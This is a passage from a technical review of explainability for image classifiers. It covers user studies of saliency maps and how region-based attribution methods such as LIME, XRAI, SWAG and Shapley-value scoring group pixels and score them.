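Neither attribution method was easier to read in general. Müller and colleagues inspected the pieces and found that Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top. In dining rooms, it tended to show the dishes on the table, which make the room easy to identify. XRAI tended to highlight areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair, a window or a dark computer screen. Without its surroundings, the screen is a dark rectangle that is hard to identify.

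The team then gave the same pieces to the network and checked whether the correct class was among its five most likely answers out of 365. For lighthouses and windmills, the correct class made the top five for 80% of the drawn pieces, 50% of the XRAI pieces, 35% of the eye-movement pieces and 30% of the Grad-CAM pieces. For offices and dining rooms, it never did, although people made few errors on most of these pieces.

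A patch on its own can therefore be obvious to a person but useless to the network. However, these figures probably understate what the network can use. The images were 95% black, and while people had no trouble ignoring the black, Jain and colleagues showed that large black areas distort the output of such networks.

Some studies tell viewers to look for object parts. In a survey for *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 people judged whether a heatmap marked a valid region of a named object. For a car, the instructions listed parts such as tyres, roof, windscreen and mirrors, as well as the whole car. Under these rules, a patch on the bodywork of a red car counts as valid whether the network responds to the car's shape or its paint. Such a survey measures how well patches match named parts, and viewers can't answer that a patch stands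 for a colour.

### Naming the part

A study's instructions can also influence which words its participants use. *SketchXplain* (2026) introduced saliency maps of faces with an example in which the open mouth is the most important feature for recognising happiness, so participants learned to read a patch as a facial feature before interpreting any maps themselves. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) left the answer more open. Its instructions mentioned colour, texture and shape as possible targets and warned that the target might not involve the main object. They also told participants that they would get visual hints but no description in words.

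Researchers can measure whether different people choose the same name. In a study for *ConEx* (2026), 58 people wrote short descriptions of image regions that stood for a concept in a network. The measure of agreement is the average similarity between the descriptions d_1, …, d_n that n people gave of the same concept:

agreement = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{a<b} cos(d_a, d_b)

Here, each description is a vector of numbers, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A second measure compares the descriptions of different concepts, which should be dissimilar. When agreement is high, viewers understand a patch in the same way, but they may all be wrong. For example, everyone may write "ear" when the network responds to the colour of the ear.

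Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether maps change the names people choose. Their 64 participants had a technical background but were not necessarily experts in machine learning. The team had further trained VGG16, a convolutional network, to recognise 20 kinds of object, several of which could appear in one photograph. Participants worked through 14 photographs, seven for the label "cat" and seven for "horse". With each photograph, they saw 12 similar training images. The network had correctly assigned the label in six of these, missed the object in three, and assigned the label wrongly in three.

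The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants saw a map, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, next to each example. Within each half, some participants also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge.

For each photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the network responded to and two or three they thought it ignored. They then predicted whether the network would assign the label. Many misread the question about ignored features, so the team analysed only the features participants believed the network used. The team also excluded two people who had misunderstood the task.

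Two of the researchers read the free-text answers, gave each feature a code, and agreed on a common list. They divided the codes into localisable features and general attributes. Localisable features, such as ears, legs, fur, the outline or a saddle, can be tied to pixels on or near the animal. General attributes, such as colour, contrast, blur, lighting or background, describe the image more broadly. The team calculated the localisable share of each participant's codes so that people who wrote long answers did not dominate the result.

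The localisable share was 54.6% without maps and 83.9% with them. The bar charts made no significant difference. For horses, participants who saw maps more often mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background.

The two groups of codes do not exactly match what a map can and cannot show. A map can highlight a tree behind a horse, but the team counted background as a general attribute. They also counted the pattern of an animal's fur as localisable, although it is a texture. Even so, a rise of 29 percentage points is strong evidence that maps lead people to describe a network in terms of object parts.

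Alqaraawi and colleagues conjecture that maps may also draw attention away from colour and contrast, because a map cannot tie such general properties to particular pixels. The experiment cannot confirm this. Participants had room for only two or three features per photograph, so a person who wrote "ears, legs, tail" could not add colour even if they thought it mattered. The experiment also did not establish how much the VGG16 relied on colour, so it is unknown whether the participants who saw maps described the network more or less accurately than the others.

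### Carrying the name over to other images

If a name captures what the network uses, it should help a person predict what the network will do with a new image. In the same experiment, participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was just significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14 (8.5 against 7.7). The maps did not make participants more confident, and the bar charts had no significant effect on accuracy.

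Both results look weaker when compared with answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71% because the network assigned the label in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants could have noticed this tendency, because nine of every 12 examples also carried the label, but they seem to have relied on whether they could see the animal themselves. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

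Participants were correct on 79.4% of the photographs that the network got right, but on fewer than half of those it got wrong. For these mistakes, the results section reports 46.9% for wrongly assigned labels and 36.7% for missed animals, while the conclusion reports 49.2% and 43.8%. The first pair fits the average for all participants. The second may describe only those who saw maps, although the paper does not say so.

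Alqaraawi and colleagues offer several reasons why the names helped so little. Legs highlighted on one horse's map appear at a different angle and size on the next. The map also does not show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether legs matter less when a saddle is visible. When the network missed an animal, the map highlighted very little, so it could not show what the network had failed to find.

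A single map is also weak evidence about a whole class. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a person would have to go through all the images of a class to draw a conclusion about it by eye. The paper uses software to combine each part's scores over many images. For a class of dogs, the eyes ranked first, and the ears and head did not differ significantly. A viewer who had seen only one map with bright ears might have ranked the ears above the head, which the data for the class do not support.

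A longer list of names does not necessarily mean better predictions either. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) divided 166 people into three groups, which saw maps made with Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, respectively. Participants used the maps to judge how accurate a classifier was, for example by estimating the share of images in a class that it would label correctly. The Grad-CAM group did best, although guided backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of map quality. The groups did not differ in their trust in the classifier or satisfaction with the maps.

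The people who saw guided backpropagation maps named more features than those who saw LIME maps. Kares and colleagues did not count this as better understanding, because they could not tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. Guided backpropagation gives viewers many parts to name because it traces edges, but Kavak and Wachinger found that it produces almost the same map for any class, so the caution is justified.

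### Inferring what the model uses

Viewers do not start from nothing when they interpret a patch. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people first assume that a model will decide as they would. They then compare the map with the explanation they would have given themselves. If P(c | x) is the viewer's belief that the model will choose class c for image x, the belief after seeing the map e is

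P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp(−λ(1 − s_c))

Here, s_c measures how similar the map is to the region the viewer would mark to justify class c, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. The network classified one image in the paper as a quill, while participants who were not shown a map favoured "toaster".

Suppose a viewer gives "toaster" a probability of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2, the similarities are 0.3 for the toaster region and 0.8 for the quill region, and λ is 5. The map then multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(5 · (0.8 − 0.3)), or about 12, which raises the probability of "quill" from 0.2 to about 0.75.

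Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group of participants predicted the network's choice between two classes without a map, and a second group did so with a map. Other people marked the regions they considered important for each class. The theory closely predicted the second group's answers from the first group's answers and the marked regions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across images. The predictions got worse when the team replaced the theory's similarity measure with a pixel-by-pixel distance.

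This is good evidence that people interpret a map using their own idea of a sensible explanation. The experiment was about classes, not factors, but the same reasoning would apply to the coloured objects from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. A viewer would mark the same pixels to justify "red" as to justify "square", so the map would not change their prior belief about which factor the model uses.

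Ratings of coloured words provide similar evidence. In the English study with random scores, Schuff and colleagues found that participants rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning higher than their colour warranted. Participants were asked to judge what mattered to a model that detects sentiment, but their ratings partly reflected what would have mattered to them. One person gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. The effect of meaning did not appear with Integrated Gradients scores, so it is less well established than the effect of word length.

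A viewer can also draw the wrong conclusion by using a map made for one question to answer another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A viewer who correctly names a bright patch "fur" could therefore still be wrong about what the network uses to recognise dogs. Elisha and colleagues tested ten attribution methods with new measures based on removing pixels but did not ask people how they read the maps, so their point about misreading is a plausible argument, not an experimental result.

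People can draw the wrong inference even from a map that is certain to be correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used line graphs of artificial data so that participants could not rely on knowledge of cats or horses. They also simulated the classifier, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph determined its decision. Four groups, 200 people in total, saw heatmaps that overlapped with this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the classifier's decisions for 20 more.

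Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, with no further drop between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the decisions, rather than slightly lowering everyone's accuracy. But even with perfect maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the classifier used, some who had predicted accurately described the wrong one. Evidently, people can keep a wrong name as long as it leads to the right predictions. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only in the group whose maps were fully correct. Outside an experiment, viewers usually cannot check whether a map is correct, so they cannot know whether to trust their sense that they understand it.

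## How do algorithms group pixels into regions and score them?

Algorithms that score regions differ mainly in whether they start with regions or pixels. Region-first methods, such as LIME, divide the image into regions and then measure how the model's output changes when whole regions are removed. Pixel-first methods, such as XRAI, compute a pixel-level attribution map and then pool its scores within each region. The resulting pictures can look alike, but a region-first score describes the joint effect of a region's pixels, while a pixel-first score summarises attributions computed for each pixel separately.

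### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME approximates a model near one input with a simpler model that people can read, usually a linear one. It needs only the original model's outputs, not its gradients.

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, by default using Quick Shift, which groups similar pixels. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several superpixel algorithms on malaria images and found that the explanations differed. In an image of a red square on black, a colour-based algorithm can easily separate the square from the background, so the whole square may get a single score.

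Next, LIME creates altered copies of the image. For each copy, it draws a random list z′ of m zeros and ones and hides every superpixel whose entry is 0, typically by painting it grey or black. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, and proposes a variant that fills the hidden superpixels with synthesised image content.

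The model then scores every copy, and LIME fits a linear function to the results:

g(z′) = w_0 + w_1 z′_1 + … + w_m z′_m

The coefficient w_j is the attribution of superpixel j. The fit minimises the squared difference between the model's output and g, but copies that resemble the original count for more. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, give the standard weight as

π(z′) = exp(−D² / σ²)

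where D is the distance between z′ and the list of all ones that represents the intact image. D² is therefore just the number of hidden superpixels, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as more of them disappear. As Mucsányi and colleagues explain, LIME also limits how many coefficients may differ from zero, so that the explanation consists of a few regions.

LIME's sampling is less local than its name suggests. If each of 50 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, about 997 of 1,000 copies have between 15 and 35 superpixels missing. LIME gives more weight to the more intact copies, but there are very few of them, so it learns mostly from images with about half of their content missing. Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's predictions on such images had little to do with what remained visible.

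The scores can also depend heavily on σ. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two regions is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. There are only four possible copies. Let q = exp(−1/σ²) be the weight of a copy with one region hidden. If LIME uses all four copies equally often, the fit gives each region the coefficient

w_1 = w_2 = q / (1 + q)

For the same model, image and regions, the scores depend on σ. With a very large σ, q is close to 1 and each region gets 0.5. With σ = 1, each gets 0.27. With a very small σ, each gets almost nothing, as in leave-one-out removal.

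A linear function cannot represent "at least one of the two" exactly. With a very large σ, the fitted function predicts 1.25 for the intact image, but the model outputs 1. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that LIME's linear approximation can be very different from the network. They also note that LIME takes a lot of computation, because every image needs its own set of copies and its own fit.

### Regions as players in a game

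The Shapley value works with regions in the same way as with pixels. Each region is a player, and v(B) is the model's output when only the regions in the set B are visible. Lin and colleagues write the value as an average over sets instead of orders:

e_j = (1/m) · Σ ( v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B) ) / C(m − 1, |B|)

The sum runs over all sets B that do not contain region j, and C(m − 1, |B|) is the number of such sets with |B| members. Dividing by this number gives every set size the same total weight. For the model that needs at least one of two regions, each region scores 0.5. This method does not require choosing σ.

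The related Banzhaf value gives every individual set the same weight:

e_j = (1/2^(m−1)) · Σ ( v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B) )

Most sets of regions contain about half of the image, so the Banzhaf value depends mainly on images with about half their content removed. LIME's coefficients equal the Banzhaf values if LIME uses every possible copy of the image once, weights the copies equally and does not limit the number of non-zero coefficients. Unlike Shapley values, the Banzhaf values of all regions need not add up to the total change in output.

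Both formulas require the model's output for every set of regions, so practical methods use approximations. One 2023 method, Explain Any Concept, computes Shapley values for regions drawn by a segmentation model. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, the method saves computation by fitting a simpler substitute for the model being explained near the image.

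### Regions from other vision models

Colour-based superpixels often split an object into several pieces or join part of it to the background. DSEG-LIME, a method by Knab and colleagues, replaces them with segments from Segment Anything (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts in almost any photograph. It leaves the rest of LIME unchanged.

SAM's segments overlap and leave gaps, so DSEG-LIME processes them before scoring. It discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree according to how much of one lies inside another. A person might be at the top of a branch, with their clothing below. DSEG-LIME then assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest top-level segment, and LIME scores the top-level segments. Users who want more detail can split the highest-scoring segments into their parts and run LIME again.

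Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs with the classifier EfficientNetB4. They adjusted four conventional algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, which averaged 21 per image. An explanation consisted of at most three regions with unusually high scores. In a separate survey, 87 people rated explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5. With standard LIME, the results were:

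| Source of the regions | Images that kept their class when only the explanation remained | Images that lost their class when the explanation was removed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything (DSEG-LIME) | 77 | 72 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 3.01 |
| Quick Shift | 68 | 33 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 2.59 |

When the classifier was given only the explanation, the methods preserved the class about equally well, with Watershed slightly ahead of SAM. They differed much more when the researchers removed the explanation from the image, likely because of redundancy. If a conventional algorithm cuts a dog into six pieces, removing three leaves enough of the dog for the classifier to recognise. SAM tends to put the whole dog into one segment, so removing that segment leaves none of the dog. The SAM explanations also covered a little more of the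 image, with an average compactness score of 0.17 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others (lower is more compact).

The deletion result therefore partly reflects the size and completeness of the regions, not how well LIME scored them. The experiment's three other LIME variants, which used different sampling or fitting procedures, support this reading. With SAM's segments, they produced almost the same deletion results as standard LIME, between 72 and 74 images.

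Survey participants judged how well each explanation matched their intuition and the predicted class, and they chose the SAM explanation as the best in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. SAM segments the image without using the classifier, so its outlines would be just as neat for a network that responds only to the background. Knab and colleagues also report that the method's advantage is less clear for models with small input images, and that conventional segmentation may work better where recognising meaningful regions requires specialist knowledge.

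*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies regions to four vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write out a chain of reasoning before answering. It investigates which parts of the image support each step of the reasoning. The models represent the image as vectors called vision tokens, each covering a small patch.

The vStream method draws regions using DINOv3, a separate network that learned from images without labels and tends to produce similar vectors for patches of the same object. An algorithm repeatedly merges similar patches and stops when the remaining groups are too different. This usually yields 16 to 128 regions, with a median of 48 for everyday photographs and 75 for charts and web pages.

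The score of a region R_k is the drop in the log-probability of the generated words y_t when the model cannot use that region:

Δ_k = Σ_t ( log p(y_t | image) − log p(y_t | image without R_k) )

Kang and colleagues block the model's attention to the region's tokens instead of blacking out its pixels, so the later layers cannot use those tokens. Some information may still get through, because the part of the model that first processes the image can mix neighbouring patches before the block takes effect.

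Measuring Δ_k directly takes an extra run for every region, so vStream predicts the score from how much the model attends to the region in each layer. Kang and colleagues trained a small linear formula on 2,000 examples in which they had measured the effects of removing random sets of regions. Averaged over the four models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured effects, compared with 0.72 for a method that removes regions one by one. The prediction took 2.1 milliseconds per word or word fragment instead of 150, fast enough to display while the model is still reasoning.

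The choice of regions also made a clear difference. On one model, Qwen3-VL, the correlation was 0.72 with regions from DINOv3, 0.65 with regions from the network SigLIP and 0.63 with regions from CLIP. Random rectangles and a regular grid also did worse than DINOv3. But each correlation measures how well the method ranks its own regions, so a higher correlation means that the effects of those regions are easier to predict. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model divides the image in the same way.

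vStream spreads each region's score over its patches in proportion to DINOv3's attention, which gives the finished maps more detail than the regions alone would. Differences in brightness within a region therefore reflect DINOv3's attention, and only the region's total score reflects the model that wrote the reasoning.

### XRAI

XRAI, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, starts from pixel scores. The two-pixel test had shown them that such scores can be unreliable individually while their sum is stable. Their algorithm takes an image, a model and an attribution method, and proceeds as follows:

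1. Segment the image six times with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, using the scale settings 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, which mainly change the size of the segments. Ignore segments smaller than 20 pixels and expand the others by 5 pixels.
2. Compute an attribution A_i for every pixel, using Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline.
3. Start with an empty mask M and an empty list T.
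4. For each unused segment s, calculate its gain, which is the attribution per pixel in the part of s that M does not yet cover: gain(s) = Σ A_i / |s∖M|, where the sum runs over the pixels in s∖M.
5. Add the segment with the highest gain to M, remove it from the pool, and append the new mask to T.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until M covers the whole image or no segments are left. Return T.

XRAI ranks the regions by the order in which their segments enter the mask. It segments the image at six scales so that the result does not depend on one setting. Each segmentation covers the whole image, so an eye may appear as its own segment, as part of a face and as part of a whole animal. Segment boundaries usually follow edges in the image, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge are often related. XRAI expands the segments in step 1 to try to keep these attributions in one segment.

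Dividing by area has a large effect on the ranking. Suppose one segment has 100 pixels whose attributions sum to 0.40, and another has 400 pixels whose attributions sum to 0.60:

| Segment | Sum of attributions | Attribution per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| 400 pixels | 0.60 | 0.0015 |

The large segment ranks first by sum, but XRAI selects the small one. If the small segment lies inside the large one, the large one is left with 300 uncovered pixels and a total attribution of 0.20 across them, so its gain falls to about 0.0007. The sum better measures how much of the output a region accounts for, while attribution per pixel shows where the evidence is most concentrated. Ranking by attribution per pixel can therefore place a large object with evenly spread evidence below a small detail with concentrated evidence.

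Kapishnikov and colleagues used a different version of step 4 for their published results. It calculates the attribution per pixel of the whole mask after adding s, not of the new part alone. This can favour small segments with little attribution. Suppose the mask already contains the 100-pixel segment, and the 400-pixel segment does not overlap it. Adding the 400-pixel segment gives a mask of 500 pixels with a sum of 1.00, or 0.0020 per pixel. Adding a 20-pixel segment with no attribution gives 120 pixels with a sum of 0.40, or 0.0033 per pixel, so the algorithm adds the 20-pixel segment first. They note that the version given in step 4 can produce better results.

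The published results still show a large benefit from grouping. In the blurred-image test that Kapishnikov and colleagues also used to compare baselines, grouping the black-and-white attributions into regions raised the score from 0.575 to 0.749 on a ResNet-50 and from 0.601 to 0.720 on an Inception network. Grad-CAM scored about the same as XRAI, with 0.760 on the ResNet-50 and 0.703 on Inception.

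Part of the benefit may come from the test. It uses compressed file size to measure how much of the image a method has restored, and scattered pixels are harder to compress than a compact region. XRAI was further ahead in a comparison with hand-drawn object outlines, scoring 0.836 to Grad-CAM's 0.742. But XRAI's segments follow edges by design, so a good match with outlines is less informative about the model than it may seem.

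XRAI and Grad-CAM also differ in how their regions grow. In a photograph of a spaniel, Grad-CAM first marked one eye and expanded from there, while XRAI selected both eyes and the snout as separate regions. In images with several objects, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the space between them.

### Superpixels built from gradients

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, use a faster pixel-first method. They compute a guided backpropagation map, take the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels, and average the results within each superpixel:

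E_j = (1/|R_j|) · Σ M_i

Here M_i is the score of pixel i, and the sum runs over the pixels in superpixel R_j. The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. On VGG16, it took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for LIME and 31 seconds for XRAI.

Their second idea is to let the gradients help draw the superpixels. The standard SLIC algorithm assigns each pixel to a nearby cluster with a similar colour. Hartley and colleagues add the gradient score as a further property, so the distance between a pixel and the centre of a cluster becomes

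D = √( (d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)² + (d_g/w_g)² )

where d_c, d_s and d_g are the differences in colour, position and gradient score, and the three w values control how much each difference counts. A smaller w makes the corresponding difference more important. Leaving out the colour term produces superpixels from gradients and position alone. Their borders then separate pixels with high scores from pixels with low scores, even where the image shows no visible edge.

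In a deletion test on ImageNet, Hartley and colleagues blacked out the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded the average class score as more of the image was removed. A lower result is better. On a ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.137 and LIME 0.125. SWAG scored 0.119 with ordinary superpixels, 0.109 with superpixels from colour and gradients, and 0.095 with superpixels from gradients alone. The gradient-based superpixels also improved LIME's score, from 0.126 with SLIC to 0.099.

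The guided backpropagation map did best before any pooling, with 0.074. Retraining the network reversed this result. This test removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy, so a lower score is again better. On photographs of birds, the unpooled map scored 0.231 and SWAG with ordinary superpixels scored 0.173. On photographs of dogs, they scored 0.435 and 0.320. A plausible explanation is that removing scattered pixels confuses a network that is already trained, but a new network can learn to use the neighbouring pixels unless the whole region is removed.

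Pooling cannot add information that the pixel scores lack. Kavak and Wachinger found that guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for any class, so averages of that map are likely to have the same weakness. When Hartley and colleagues replaced the pixel scores in their own method, plain gradients did no better in the deletion test than a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. The two scored 0.190 and 0.188, only slightly better than random noise at 0.210.

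When superpixels are drawn from gradients, the same map provides both the regions and their scores, so an error in the map can affect both. Using more superpixels improved the deletion results, but beyond about 200 to 300, the highlighted area matched the object's location less well.

### Named segments across a dataset

A superpixel exists only in its own image, so no one can average "superpixel 17" over a thousand photographs. Segment Attribution Tables, which *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* introduced in 2025, use segments with names. For each class, the researchers asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts, edited the list, and had a segmentation model called DINO-X find those parts in every image. The attribution map can come from any method. Each image gets a table with one row per segment, showing its name, size, position and mean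 attribution:

ā_j = (1/|R_j|) · Σ A_i

The ranking uses |ā_j|, the absolute value of this mean. Pixels with opposite signs within a segment therefore cancel before the sign disappears. Other pooling rules treat signs differently, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two segments have the same size. In one of them, the positive attributions sum to +0.30 and the negative ones to −0.35. The other contains only positive attributions, which sum to +0.10:

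| Pooling rule | Segment with +0.30 and −0.35 | Segment with +0.10 | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | −0.05 | 0.10 | the second |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.05 | 0.10 | the second |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.65 | 0.10 | the first |

XRAI keeps the signs, so it would rank the mixed segment below one with no attribution. Segment Attribution Tables take the absolute value after averaging. SWAG takes it for each pixel beforehand, although its scores are gradients, not contributions to the output. The sum of absolute values shows that the mixed segment contains a lot of attribution, but not that the positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Taking the absolute value at the end gives two segments of the same size the same rank if one has −0.40 and the other +0.40, although the first is evidence against the class and the second is evidence for it.

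A part that is visible in one photograph may be missing from the next, so combining the tables requires another choice. Relative aggregation averages a segment's scores over only the images in which the segmentation model found it. Absolute aggregation includes every image and gives missing segments a score of zero, or the last rank. DINO-X found a tongue in 14 of 100 photographs of chihuahuas. In those 14, the tongue's average rank was 2.9, about the same as the nose's. Over all 100, the tongue's average rank was 8.7 and the nose's was 3.2. The relative rank measures how strongly the map marks a tongue when one is visible, while the absolute rank also depends on how often one is visible.

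The zebra results show how averaging over area can affect a part's rank. Stripes ranked eighth of the twelve parts, behind the ears, head, nose, eyes, legs, mane and tail. The network may have relied little on stripes, but they also cover much of a zebra, so even a large total attribution would give a low average per pixel. Ranking the parts by total attribution could have put stripes much higher.

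A test with planted watermarks provides clearer evidence, because the researchers controlled how useful the watermark was. They trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and placed a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images. They computed the tables on test images that all had watermarks. When 10% or fewer of the zebra training images had a watermark, the watermark's average rank was between 9 and 10 out of 12. At 15%, it rose to about 5, and at 25%, it reached 2.3, ahead of every part of the animal.

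The table showed that the networks had started to respond to the watermark while most of their predictions were still correct without it. The problem became clear from accuracy only later. With watermarks on 25% of the zebra training images, accuracy on test images with and without a watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points. With watermarks on all the zebra training images, the difference was 50 points, because the network called every image with a watermark a zebra and every image without one a horse.

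However, the table could report the watermark only because the researchers had included "watermark" in the list of segments. The same limitation applies to parts that the segmentation model misses or mislabels. The watermark also moved from corner to corner, so it would have been hard to find by comparing the positions of bright pixels, but the named segment grouped those positions in one row.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) links regions to names by measuring how much the superpixels associated with a concept such as grassland overlap with those that drive a decision such as "cow".

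### Why adding up pixels is not the same as scoring a group

As in the 100-pixel example, a pixel-first and a region-first method can disagree even if they use the same regions. The same happens when every variable is necessary. For example, a model might output 1 when three variables are all present and 0 otherwise. In the Shapley calculation, only the last variable to arrive raises the output. Each variable comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and the scores of any two add up to 2/3.

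Now merge those two variables into one region, so that the model has two players. The region comes last in one of two possible orders and gets 1/2. The third variable also gets 1/2, up from 1/3, although neither the variable nor the model has changed. Other scoring rules give different answers again:

| Scoring rule | Each variable alone | Sum for two variables | The same two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
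| Leave-one-out removal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding leave-one-out scores counts the same effect twice, because removing either variable alone brings the output to 0. The two Banzhaf values sum to the merged score here, but the three individual values sum to only 3/4.

Integrated Gradients gives the same result as the Shapley value for a smooth version of this model, f = x_1 · x_2 · x_3. With a baseline of zero and all three variables at 1, each variable gets 1/3. XRAI would therefore find a total attribution of 2/3 in a region containing two of them, however the other regions are drawn. A Shapley calculation with regions as players gives the same region 1/2, and removing the region lowers the output by 1. All three figures are calculated correctly, but only the last measures the effect of removing the region.

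The difference can become large when one part of an image has many more regions than another. Suppose a model needs every part of an object and also its background. If the object is one region and the background is another, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. If a segmentation algorithm cuts the object into nine pieces and leaves the background whole, each of the ten regions gets 0.1. The object's pieces then total 0.9, and the background seems much less important, although the model has not changed. Colour-based algorithms can easily divide an image this way when a patterned object stands in front of a plain wall.

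## Do the computed regions match units that mean something?

A region can be meaningful by three standards. It meets the visual standard if it looks like an object or part of one to an ordinary viewer, the expert standard if it matches a unit that specialists work with, and the model standard if the model responds to it as a unit. A segmentation algorithm that ignores the model can easily meet the visual standard but fail the model standard.

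### A clean outline around the wrong unit

Suppose a model outputs 1 if all 76 pixels along the edge of a 20 by 20 square are on, and 0 otherwise. The 324 pixels inside the edge have no effect. A segmentation algorithm outlines the whole square, which any viewer would recognise as an object. Removing the square lowers the output by 1, so the square gets the highest possible score, although 81% of its pixels are irrelevant. The unit the model uses is a frame one pixel wide, which few viewers would pick out as a part.

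The units that experts use can also differ from visible objects. Surgeons who remove a gallbladder first identify the hepatocystic triangle, a space bordered by the liver and two ducts. An untrained viewer would see no object there, and a network trained on surgical images won't necessarily treat the triangle as a unit.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, offer a mathematical version of the model standard. They break a model's output down into interactions, each with an effect I(T) that depends on a set of variables T. An AND interaction takes effect only when every variable in T is present, as when a language model needs all the words of "raining cats and dogs" to recognise heavy rain. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one variable in T is present. Zheng and colleagues prove that the Shapley value divides each effect equally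 among the variables in T. For a region S, they count only the interactions that involve all of S:

φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S| / |T|) · I(T)

If φ(S) differs from the sum of the Shapley values in S, some interactions involve only part of the region. The edge model has a single AND interaction, which involves the 76 pixels of the square's frame and has an effect of 1. The Shapley values of the square's pixels add up to 1, but φ(S) is 0 for the whole square because no interaction involves the inner pixels. For the frame alone, both numbers are 1.

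The formula detects regions that are too large, since adding even one inner pixel to the frame reduces φ(S) to 0, but it does not detect regions that are too small. Half of the frame gets 0.5 from both calculations, and the two always agree for a single pixel. Like an exact Shapley value, φ(S) is practical to calculate only for a small number of variables.

### How far LIME's explanations depend on the segmentation

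Several experiments changed LIME's segmentation and kept the model fixed. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* did this for a ResNet50 that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, the paper compared LIME's top region with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.52 with LIME's default Quick Shift settings, 0.89 with tuned Quick Shift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed.

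Choosing different superpixels can therefore nearly double the agreement with a person. However, the researchers tuned every method except the default to maximise this overlap, so the result is about how well the regions match the visual and expert standards. It does not show that the network relied on the marked area.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, also tested how well the explanations matched the model. They trained a ResNet-50 on scanned documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. For regions, they used superpixels, boxes around printed text located by text-recognition software, and regular grids. They measured the fit (R²) of LIME's linear model and the rank correlation between repeated runs. They also recorded the average class score as they restored regions (insertion) or removed them (deletion), starting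 with the most important.

| Regions | Correlation between runs | Fit of the linear model | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Shift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

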